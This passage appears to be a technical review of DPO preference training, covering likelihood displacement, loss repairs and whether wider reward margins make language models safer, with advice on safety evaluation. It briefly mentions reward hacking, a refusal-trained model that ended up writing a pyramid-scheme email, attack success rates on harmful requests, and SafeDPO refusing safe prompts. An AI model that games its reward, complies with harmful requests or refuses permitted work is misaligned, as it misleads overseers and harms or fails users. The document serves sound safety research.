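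Razin and colleagues observed the same effect in real models, which have thousands of dimensions. They trained OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. Averaged over several runs, the largest drop in the probability of "No" was from 85% to 1%. After five training steps, "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points on average. By step 25, however, most of the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front, which is harmless, so the catastrophic shift to "Yes" was temporary.

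For longer responses, let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of the hidden vectors over all tokens of the preferred and dispreferred response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

H⁺·H⁻ − |H⁺|²

This is the earlier expression for the preferred log probability with its sign reversed and hidden vectors in place of gradients. A high score therefore predicts that the preferred log probability will fall. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The preferred responses rose in log probability in the lowest-scoring group and fell further as the group's score increased. The number of wording differences between the two responses did not predict the falls.

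### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

The main experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals, and used 85% of them for training. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one. The researchers then trained each model with DPO for one pass over its own pairs.

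Although this training was meant only to encourage refusals, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. In one example, both of Llama's original responses were refusals to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Such pairs resemble "No" and "Never", and they tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer. Razin and colleagues compared three remedies: adding a likelihood term to the loss, using human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal, and keeping only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The table gives the average change in the preferred responses' log probability.

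| Training | Gemma | Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO, lowest 5% of CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose |

Filtering raised the refusal rate more than the likelihood term did. But the filter kept only 5% of the training data, about 18 pairs, and the benefit disappeared when Razin and colleagues kept more than 15%. They did not test training on 18 random pairs, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from using less data. Less training could explain why the refusal rate fell less, but not why it rose.

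This result matters for Hard Preference Sampling because the hard dispreferred responses that the method emphasises may often be other refusals when the prompt is unsafe. A developer who wants more refusals should therefore check that each pair contains a refusal and a harmful answer.

Later work has found displacement in other settings. *ACPO* (2026) reports that, in a model that processes images and text, the preferred response's implicit reward peaked early and DPO then lowered it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Displacement is especially risky in these tasks because few responses are correct, so the lost probability can easily go to wrong ones.

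### Why the dispreferred response can dominate

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trace the problem to the loss itself. If M is the scaled DPO margin, the slope of the loss with respect to each probability is

- Preferred: −β σ(−M) / π(y⁺ | x)
- Dispreferred: β σ(−M) / π(y⁻ | x)

When the preferred response has a probability of 10% and the dispreferred one has a probability of 1%, the DPO loss is ten times as sensitive to a small change in the dispreferred probability as to the same change in the preferred one. The loss also approaches zero as the dispreferred probability does, whatever positive probability the preferred response has. DPO can therefore reduce its loss without making the preferred response more likely.

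These slopes do not fully explain why the preferred response becomes less likely, because training adjusts the model's weights rather than its probabilities directly. In terms of log probabilities, the two slopes are equal and opposite. If a model had a separate adjustable score for each response, every DPO step would raise the preferred score, lower the dispreferred score by the same amount and leave the other scores unchanged. In the opening example, the preferred response's probability would have risen from 20% to 49% by the time the margin reached 2.3.

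The preferred response can become less likely only because the model uses the same weights for both responses. This is more likely to happen when g⁻, the gradient of the dispreferred response's log probability, is longer than g⁺, the gradient for the preferred response. The slope of a token's log probability with respect to its own score is 1 minus its probability, so it is 0.1 for a token at 90% and 0.99 for a token at 1%. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses therefore tends to shorten g⁺ by making those responses more likely, and DPO tends to lengthen g⁻ by making the dispreferred response less likely.

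Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. Under DPO, the log probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred responses fell, but the dispreferred response's fell faster. Developers rarely repeat the same data this often, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

### When a fall is harmless or useful

The filtered refusal run shows that a fall in the preferred response's probability can be harmless. The model can refuse in many ways, so one refusal can become much less likely while refusals as a whole become more common. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives an example where a response similar in meaning to the preferred one gained probability.

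A fall in the preferred response's probability can even be the right outcome. "Preferred" only means better than one other response, and there may be much better ones. Suppose the reward weight exp(r) is 10 for the preferred response, 1 for the dispreferred response and about 30 for every other response. If β = 1 and their starting probabilities are 20%, 20% and 60% in total, the ideal policy for the KL-penalised objective gives them about 10%, 1% and 89%. If the other responses were harmful and had a weight of 0.1, the ideal policy would give those responses less than 3% in total. The pair's label is the same in both cases, so the developer cannot use it to determine which case applies.

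*From r to Q* (2024) argues that the preferred responses should become less likely during DPO if developers first fine-tune the model on them. DPO's implicit reward is proportional to log(π/π_ref). The average of this log ratio over the reference model's own responses is minus a KL divergence, so it is zero before DPO and negative once the policy has changed. After fine-tuning, the preferred responses resemble the reference model's own, so their average implicit reward should fall too. Without this fine-tuning, the paper found little trend in the average implicit reward, and the preferred responses' rewards stayed above zero. The argument explains why some decline is normal, but not which responses become more likely instead.

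### When DPO and reinforcement learning share an optimum

Because the KL penalty carries over the reference model's biases, even the ideal policy can favour a dispreferred response. Let δ be the log probability of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. The ideal policy for KL-penalised reinforcement learning has

δ = δ_ref + (reward difference)/β

With a reward difference of ln 2 and β = 0.1, the last term is 6.9. If the reference model has δ_ref = −10, the ideal policy has δ = −3.1 and still assigns a higher probability to the dispreferred response.

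In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO and reinforcement learning optimise the same objective only if the ideal policy favours the preferred response in every training pair. They found that 45.5% of pairs violated this condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1.

Their condition does not seem to determine whether the two methods agree. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy is flexible enough, DPO's optimum with unlimited data is also δ = −3.1, so the methods agree even though the condition fails. If every judge prefers the same response, DPO has no finite optimum, so the methods differ even when the condition holds. Gopalan and colleagues give a better criterion for Bradley-Terry data, which is that the methods share an optimum when the policy can represent the true rewards. The condition from Yang and colleagues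 then determines whether that optimum favours the preferred response.

The quality of the reference model still matters in practice. Yang and colleagues damaged Llama-3-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on dispreferred responses from 20–40% of the dataset, then trained it on the remaining pairs with correct labels. DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 15–17% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24–28% for their own method, which adds a target margin based on the reference model's probabilities.

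### Repairs and their costs

Several losses replace the DPO margin with a quantity that penalises a fall in the preferred response's likelihood. The table shows this quantity, before multiplication by β, for the two outcomes in the opening example. It is zero before training, and a positive value means the loss has fallen.

| Loss | Both fall (10%, 1%) | Preferred rises (40%, 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 |
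| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | −1.2 | 2.3 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | −0.05 | 1.2 |
| Balanced Preference Optimization, α = 1 | −0.7 | 0.7 |

DPO-Positive (Pal and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a penalty from DPO's reward margin, equal to λ times the amount by which the preferred response's implicit reward has fallen below zero. A large enough drop in the dispreferred response's probability can still outweigh this penalty. With λ = 5, a 64-fold drop offsets a halving of the preferred response's probability. Once the preferred response is above its starting probability, the loss is the same as DPO's. In a small simulation by Cho and colleagues, DPO-Positive kept one preferred response near its starting probability without making it more likely, and failed to suppress some responses outside the training pairs.

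Bounded DPO (BDPO), proposed by Cho and colleagues, replaces the dispreferred response's probability in the loss with the mixture

λ π(y⁻ | x) + (1 − λ) π_ref(y⁻ | x)

With λ = 0.5, the mixture never falls below half the reference probability, so suppressing the dispreferred response can add at most ln 2 to the unscaled margin. Any further gain has to come from raising the preferred response's probability. If the loss on a single pair never rises during training, the preferred response keeps at least half its original probability. This guarantee does not extend to training on a whole dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

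BDPO pushes down the probability of bad responses less strongly than DPO does. When the dispreferred response has fallen from 20% to 1%, the factor 1/π(y⁻ | x) in the DPO slope is 100, but the matching factor in BDPO is 4.8. This is a drawback if the response is dangerous and the developer wants it to be as unlikely as possible.

On IFEval, a test of 541 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.3% with BDPO, 73.5% with DPO plus a likelihood term, 72.7% with DPO and 72.5% with DPO-Positive. Cho and colleagues ran each method once, so these small differences could be due to chance.

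Balanced Preference Optimization (*BPO*; Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a balanced margin, which is the smaller of two numbers, the preferred response's implicit reward and −α times the dispreferred response's. Each step therefore trains only on the response that gives the smaller number. By definition, a positive balanced margin means the preferred response is more likely than it was under the reference model, but training is not guaranteed to reach a positive margin.

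BPO raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests to 46.7%, compared with 41.0% for DPO and 44.9% for DPO-Positive. The gain over DPO is 5.7 points. The paper's abstract gives it as 11.7, which is the gain over the untrained model's 35.0%. About 4.7 of the 5.7 points come from AIME 2024, where BPO solved nine of 30 problems and DPO solved two. When Sun and colleagues changed only the margin and kept DPO's logistic loss, the average rose by 3.5 points.

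A simpler repair is to add −α log π(y⁺ | x) to the DPO loss, which directly raises the preferred response's probability. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the Llama developers used such a term. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the term largely prevented this probability from falling in a length-normalised version of DPO.

The added term can easily dominate training. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, it initially pushes up the preferred response's probability 20 times as strongly as the DPO part does. The DPO part then weakens as the margin grows, while the added term keeps its full weight, so training increasingly becomes imitation of the preferred responses. In Cho and colleagues' Qwen run, the preferred responses' probability approached 100% and the model moved far from the reference model. A smaller α reduces this problem but may not prevent displacement.

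*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty. Its SquaredPO loss uses β(log t)/t as the implicit reward, where t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability. DPO uses β log t. The penalty for lowering a preferred response's probability then grows as t falls. But (log t)/t is highest at t = e, so the loss also discourages making a preferred response more than about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model. The probability of a long response often changes by far more than that. Pipano and colleagues report that SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

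SquaredPO replaces the KL divergence with a different penalty but still follows from the Bradley-Terry model. The other repairs weaken or break the link between the margin and that model. The repairs can also resist useful falls in the preferred response's likelihood, and their benefits are uncertain. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with DPO and 19 other losses, including DPO-Positive, using five random seeds each. None was significantly better than DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons. The test could miss moderate gains, since even the largest improvement over DPO, 4.1 points, was not significant.

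### What to log beside the margin

Developers should log the implicit rewards of the preferred and dispreferred responses separately. In *ACPO*, three DPO-based methods all ended with a margin of about 27, but their preferred rewards differed widely. For ordinary DPO, the preferred reward was about +2 and the dispreferred reward was about −25, so nearly all of the margin came from making the dispreferred response less likely.

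The average can hide large drops on a few prompts, so the log should also include the share of preferred responses that are less likely under the trained model than under the reference model. Dividing each change in log probability by response length makes short and long responses easier to compare.

Cho and colleagues also track the logarithm of the two responses' combined probability. In the opening example, the combined probability falls from 40% to 11%, but it rises to 44% in the outcome where the preferred response becomes more likely. This measure covers only two exact texts, so it doesn't show whether probability has shifted to a paraphrase or to a harmful answer.

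The developer has to sample answers from the model to find out which responses became more likely. They can generate several answers to a fixed set of training and held-out prompts at each checkpoint, including the first few, and have a judge label them. For safety training, the refusal rate and the harmful-response rate on unsafe prompts matter most. If the preferred reward falls while these rates hold steady or improve, the displacement is probably benign. If refusals fall while the margin grows, the developer should stop the run and look for pairs in which both responses are refusals or both are harmful.

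## Testing whether wider margins make a model safer

A reward margin compares two existing responses, but a model's safety depends on the responses it generates. Few experiments have measured both margins and safety. Those that counted harmful answers show that training with a target margin can make a model safer when each pair contrasts a safe response with an unsafe one. They also show that a model can learn to distinguish preferred from rejected responses in almost all its training pairs and still comply with more than half of the harmful requests in a test.

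### From a wider margin to a safer answer

The argument for wide margins has four steps, each with its own assumption.

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A wider margin makes the dispreferred response less likely | The margin did not grow only because the preferred response became more likely |
| A less likely dispreferred response means less harmful text | The dispreferred response is harmful and the preferred one is not |
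| Harmful answers to the prompt become rarer overall | The lost probability does not go to other harmful answers |
| The model becomes safer on new prompts | What it learned carries over to requests outside the training data |

For example, if the preferred response's probability rises from 0.1% to 10%, the unscaled DPO margin grows by 4.6 even though the dispreferred response is as likely as before.

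Harmful answers also come in many wordings. Suppose a model answers a dangerous question harmfully 10% of the time, and those answers are spread evenly over 1,000 texts. If training eliminates one of these texts, the margin over that text becomes infinite, but the model still answers harmfully about 9.99% of the time. The rate falls much further only if the model also learns to avoid the others. In the small experiment on agreement and disagreement described earlier, implicit rewards mostly did not carry over to paraphrases.

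Where the margin falls within a response also matters, because a model writes from beginning to end. If training separates two responses only in their later tokens, the model still begins by complying as often as before. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, with the safer response preferred. On AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests, a safety classifier rated 45.2% of the model's answers as safe. A version of DPO that emphasises the opening tokens raised the share to 82.1%. The paper's explanation is that safe and unsafe answers usually differ from the start, where the model either refuses or agrees to help.

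### What the Hard Preference Sampling experiments measured

Zou and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already been supervised fine-tuned. They trained it on either HH-RLHF, which contains multi-turn conversations, or PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains single questions and answers, and tested each resulting model on both datasets. The table gives the unscaled margins for three versions of DPO, followed in brackets by the external reward from ArmoRM, a reward model they did not use in training.

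| Trained on | Tested on | Plackett-Luce | Pairwise | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | −0.795 (0.430) | 0.349 (0.431) | 2.723 (0.430) |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.144 (0.407) | 1.346 (0.407) | 5.725 (0.407) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | −6.852 (0.412) | −5.441 (0.417) | −5.359 (0.407) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF | −5.122 (0.435) | −5.053 (0.437) | −4.816 (0.438) |

HPS had the widest margin in every row, but the external reward barely changed. That reward was 0.425 on HH-RLHF and 0.406 on PKU-SafeRLHF before preference training. The misleading 442.51% gain in margin discussed earlier came with no change in external reward.

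The two PKU-SafeRLHF tests are hard to reconcile with the safety argument. HPS had a margin of 5.725 after training on the other dataset and −5.359 after training on PKU-SafeRLHF. This difference corresponds to a factor of about 65,000 in the odds of the preferred response over the dispreferred one, but the external reward was 0.407 both times. On HH-RLHF, the HPS model with the negative margin had the higher external reward, 0.438 against 0.430.

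Zou and colleagues also tested HPS with four other implicit-reward methods, which gives 15 combinations of method and ranking loss. Across these 15, the correlation between margin and external reward, calculated from their published results, is 0.01 on HH-RLHF and 0.36 on PKU-SafeRLHF. With only 15 points, even the larger correlation could easily be due to chance. These results do not support a link between margins and safety, but they do not rule one out, because external reward measures general quality rather than harm.

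Zou and colleagues interpret a negative margin as a sign that harmful outputs are more likely. If so, the Plackett-Luce model, with a margin of −0.795, should be more harmful than the starting model, which has a margin of zero by definition. But human raters gave the Plackett-Luce model a slightly higher overall score than the starting model in the user study below.

Part of HPS's extra margin may reflect a larger change to the model. Zou and colleagues report that, with β = 0.1, the KL divergence from the reference model is 11.8 for HPS and 8.5 for pairwise DPO. A fair test would compare the two methods at the same divergence.

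### Better answers, but not a measure of harm

The judged comparisons are better evidence for HPS. Zou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large language model, compare HPS's answers with those from each alternative. Some comparisons were ties.

| HPS compared with | HH-RLHF: wins | HH-RLHF: losses | PKU-SafeRLHF: wins | PKU-SafeRLHF: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.9% | 13.2% | 67.1% | 5.2% |
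| Pairwise DPO | 58.7% | 13.6% | 56.1% | 11.2% |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 57.6% | 13.9% | 57.7% | 10.4% |

These are large differences, although the external reward model disagrees on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it scored pairwise DPO higher than HPS.

In the user study, 20 people rated answers to 30 prompts, half from each dataset, on a scale from 1 to 5. HPS scored 3.93, pairwise DPO 3.82, Plackett-Luce DPO 3.69 and the starting model 3.63. Each model received 600 ratings, but for only 30 answers. If the gap between HPS and pairwise DPO varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average gap would be about 0.09, and the observed gap of 0.11 could easily be chance.

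Both evaluations covered correctness, helpfulness, safety and clarity, but Zou and colleagues published only overall results. HPS could have won by being clearer or more helpful without being any safer. They report no harmful-response rate in the main text or the appendices, so their claim that HPS reduces harmful content depends on the margin alone.

Their sampling method would also hide harm. They generated five answers per prompt and reported the highest-scoring one for each metric. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a prompt are harmful and the scorer always ranks them below the harmless ones. The best of five independent answers is then harmful only 0.2% of the time, but a user who receives a single answer still has a 30% chance of getting a harmful one.

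### Easily separated pairs, unsafe models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted harmful answers in *More is Less*. They used DPO to train six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, changing only the source of the response pairs between runs. They then gave each model 100 AdvBench requests and had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of answers rated 5. The table gives the average and range over the six models.

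| Preferred and dispreferred responses | Average attack success | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response, model's own response | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger model's response, model's own response | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's response, model's own response | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best and worst from six models | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original human-labelled pair | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best and worst from eleven models | 22% | 4–39% |
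| Best and worst of the model's own responses | 14% | 1–29% |

Training on the model's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models. With 100 requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the gap between 54% and 14% is far too large to be due to chance.

The models trained with GPT-4o's responses as the preferred ones were less safe, but their DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. When the preferred responses were the model's own, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high. Wang and colleagues do not report margins, but a pair with a loss of 0.01 must have a scaled margin of about 4.6, so the less safe models had much wider margins on their training pairs.

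A simple linear classifier could also tell GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned superficial differences in style instead of what makes an answer safe. They tried to find which feature was responsible, starting from data that gave an attack success rate of 51%. Matching the average length of the two responses lowered the rate to 49%, removing formatting differences raised it to 60%, and matching relevance to the prompt raised it to 53%.

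Another possible explanation is that the labels were worse. When the preferred response always comes from GPT-4o, the model's own response is labelled as dispreferred even if it is a good refusal. Training then lowers the probability of the model's own way of refusing, much as in the refusal experiment by Razin, Malladi and colleagues. When a reward model picks the best and worst of the model's own responses, a good refusal is more likely to be preferred. The experiment changed both where the responses came from and how they were labelled, so it cannot separate these explanations.

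Across all the datasets, the safest models came from pairs that the classifier could separate moderately well. Pairs of very similar responses may carry too weak a safety signal or have unreliable labels. The result resembles that of the selection experiment by Xiao and colleagues, in which pairs with the narrowest and widest gaps both led to worse answers than pairs in between.

The training margin can widen without changing a model's behaviour. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) tried to make a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model safer with DPO. In one attempt, the training margin reached what they call a perfect 1.0, but the model's free generation did not change. None of their three DPO attempts stopped the model from complying with harmful requests, but supervised fine-tuning on safe answers did.

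A sudden rise in reward can also be a sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without behaving better. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) reports that the implicit reward under ordinary DPO surged after 1,000 steps while the loss collapsed, and interprets this as reward hacking.

### A target margin that did reduce harm

The best evidence in favour of margins comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*. They used a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 27,000 training pairs, in which annotators had marked the more helpful response, the safer response, and whether each response was safe at all. SafeDPO changes the pairs according to these labels:

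- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both responses are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

It then subtracts a target margin Δ inside the DPO loss, but only for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Kim and colleagues also added Δ to three ordinary versions of DPO, which allows a direct test of the target margin. The next table gives the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers that a separate safety model rated harmless.

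| Training pairs | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful response preferred | 38.6% | 43.8% | 49.5% | 51.6% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 50.5% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| Safer response preferred | 76.8% | 86.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |

Safety rose with every increase in Δ in all three rows. This clearly favours a target margin, but the choice of pairs mattered more. Preferring the safer response over the more helpful one added 38 points without any target, while raising Δ from 0 to 10 added 12 to 17 points. With the SafeDPO pairs and Δ = 10, 97.2% of answers were harmless.

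In the first row, the target may work mostly by filtering the data. When the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the formula adds Δ to the margin instead of subtracting it. With Δ = 10, the initial gradient weight of such a pair falls from 0.5 to 0.00005, so the pair has almost no effect on training. Removing all pairs with an unsafe preferred response gives 50.5%, close to the target's 51.6%.

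Filtering cannot explain the gains in the other two rows. In those rows, the target works as it does in HPS and almost doubles the initial weight of pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, so these pairs count for more than pairs that differ only in helpfulness or in the degree of safety. Simply doubling their weight might have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues did not test this and report no measured margins, so it is unclear whether wider margins improved safety.

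*BSO* (2026) criticises the target Δ as a heuristic that does not follow from SafeDPO's objective. Kim and colleagues answer with a proof that Δ leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because that policy never gives an unsafe response. Both points can be true, because the proof describes an ideal policy after complete training, while Δ clearly changes what a real model learns in three passes through the data. A very large target can also make answers less helpful, as happened with SafeDPO at Δ = 50.

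Safety had a drawback even at Δ = 10. Kim and colleagues tested the models on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Some of the safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

| Method | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, more helpful response preferred | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, safer response preferred | 81.5% | 4.0% |
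| SafeRLHF (reinforcement learning) | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO gave no harmful answers but fully or partly refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts. Measuring only the harmful-response rate would have missed these refusals. The result of zero harmful answers in 200 is also compatible with a true harmful-response rate of up to about 2%.

### Separation between safe and harmful prompts

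A different kind of separation does correlate with safety. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at the hidden vectors that a model computes from a prompt before it writes an answer. After preference training, the vectors for safe and harmful prompts tend to form two separate clusters. Haldar and colleagues measured this separation with the Bhattacharyya distance, which is larger when the clusters overlap less.

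One study trained five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters using DPO and three related losses. Models with a larger distance had a lower attack success rate on AdvBench, with a correlation of −0.44 (p = 0.027). This correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation in attack success rate between models.

The link is weaker than the p-value suggests. The plot uses the logarithm of the attack success rate, but for the 20 trained models in the results table, the correlation between the distance and the rate itself is only about −0.30, which could be chance. The distance was also a poor guide to the best loss, since the loss with the largest distance had the lowest attack success rate for only one of the five starting models.

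Changing the training pairs gave a more consistent result. In one dataset, both responses to a safe prompt were real answers, while in the other the dispreferred response was a refusal, so the model also had to learn when not to refuse. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the second dataset increased the distance and lowered the attack success rate for all four losses. For DPO, the rate fell from 8.8% to 6.2%.

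This distance compares prompts, while a reward margin compares responses to the same prompt, so these results do not show that wide reward margins make a model safer. Researchers have begun to use the distance to measure safety, and *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) uses it as a robustness metric. The correlation is too weak for the distance to replace testing the model's answers.

### How to test the claim

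The developer needs harmful requests that were not in the training data and harmless requests that resemble them. Each model should generate only one answer per prompt, at the settings users will get. The token limit should also be high enough for complete answers. Menezes and colleagues found that a limit of 512 tokens cut off up to 32% of answers, so they regenerated them all with a limit of 1,024.

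The judge should assess separately whether an answer to a harmful request is harmful and whether the model refused a harmless request. It should be unrelated to any reward model used in training. When Kim and colleagues scored SafeRLHF with models very similar to those used to train it, it appeared far better than its rivals in average helpfulness and harmlessness, but independent judges did not confirm this.

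Simple word searches are an unreliable way to measure whether attacks succeed. For one Mistral model in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a keyword method gave an attack success rate of 90%, while GPT-4o as the judge gave 4%. Language model judges can also fail. The judge that Menezes and colleagues used returned refusals instead of scores for two of six safety questions in one benchmark, whatever the answer was, and the results omitted these questions without notice. The developer should therefore report missing scores and have people check a sample of the rest.

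A test needs about 1,500 harmful prompts per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a harmful-response rate of 5% from one of 3% at the 5% significance level. The 218 safety prompts in the test by Menezes and colleagues are enough to distinguish 5% from about 12.5%.

Errors by the judge increase the number of prompts the test needs. If the judge misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the measured rates become 6.4% and 4.6%, and the number of prompts rises to about 2,600.

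Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because a paired test such as McNemar's uses only the prompts on which the models differ. About 800 prompts are enough if the safer model gives a safe answer to 3% of prompts where the other model's answer is unsafe, and the reverse happens on 1%. The number of harmless prompts has to be calculated separately, since the rate of needless refusals may differ from the rate of unsafe answers.

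Suppose the developer trains with four losses, using three random seeds for each, and saves five checkpoints per run. This gives 60 models and, with 1,500 harmful prompts per model, 90,000 answers to judge. To relate margin to harm, the developer should also measure every checkpoint's unscaled DPO margin on the same held-out pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe response.

Margins usually grow during training, and harm may fall for unrelated reasons, so the two can correlate within a run even if neither affects the other. The developer should therefore compare models trained with different losses at the same KL divergence from the reference model. Checkpoints from the same run also aren't independent, so the developer should estimate uncertainty from the 12 runs, not the 60 models.

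If the safety claim is right, models trained with wider-margin losses should give fewer harmful answers at the same KL divergence, without more needless refusals. A stricter test is to fit the relation between margin and harm on three of the losses, then use it to predict the harmful-response rate for the fourth. If the margin predicts this rate no better than KL divergence alone, it doesn't help in judging safety.
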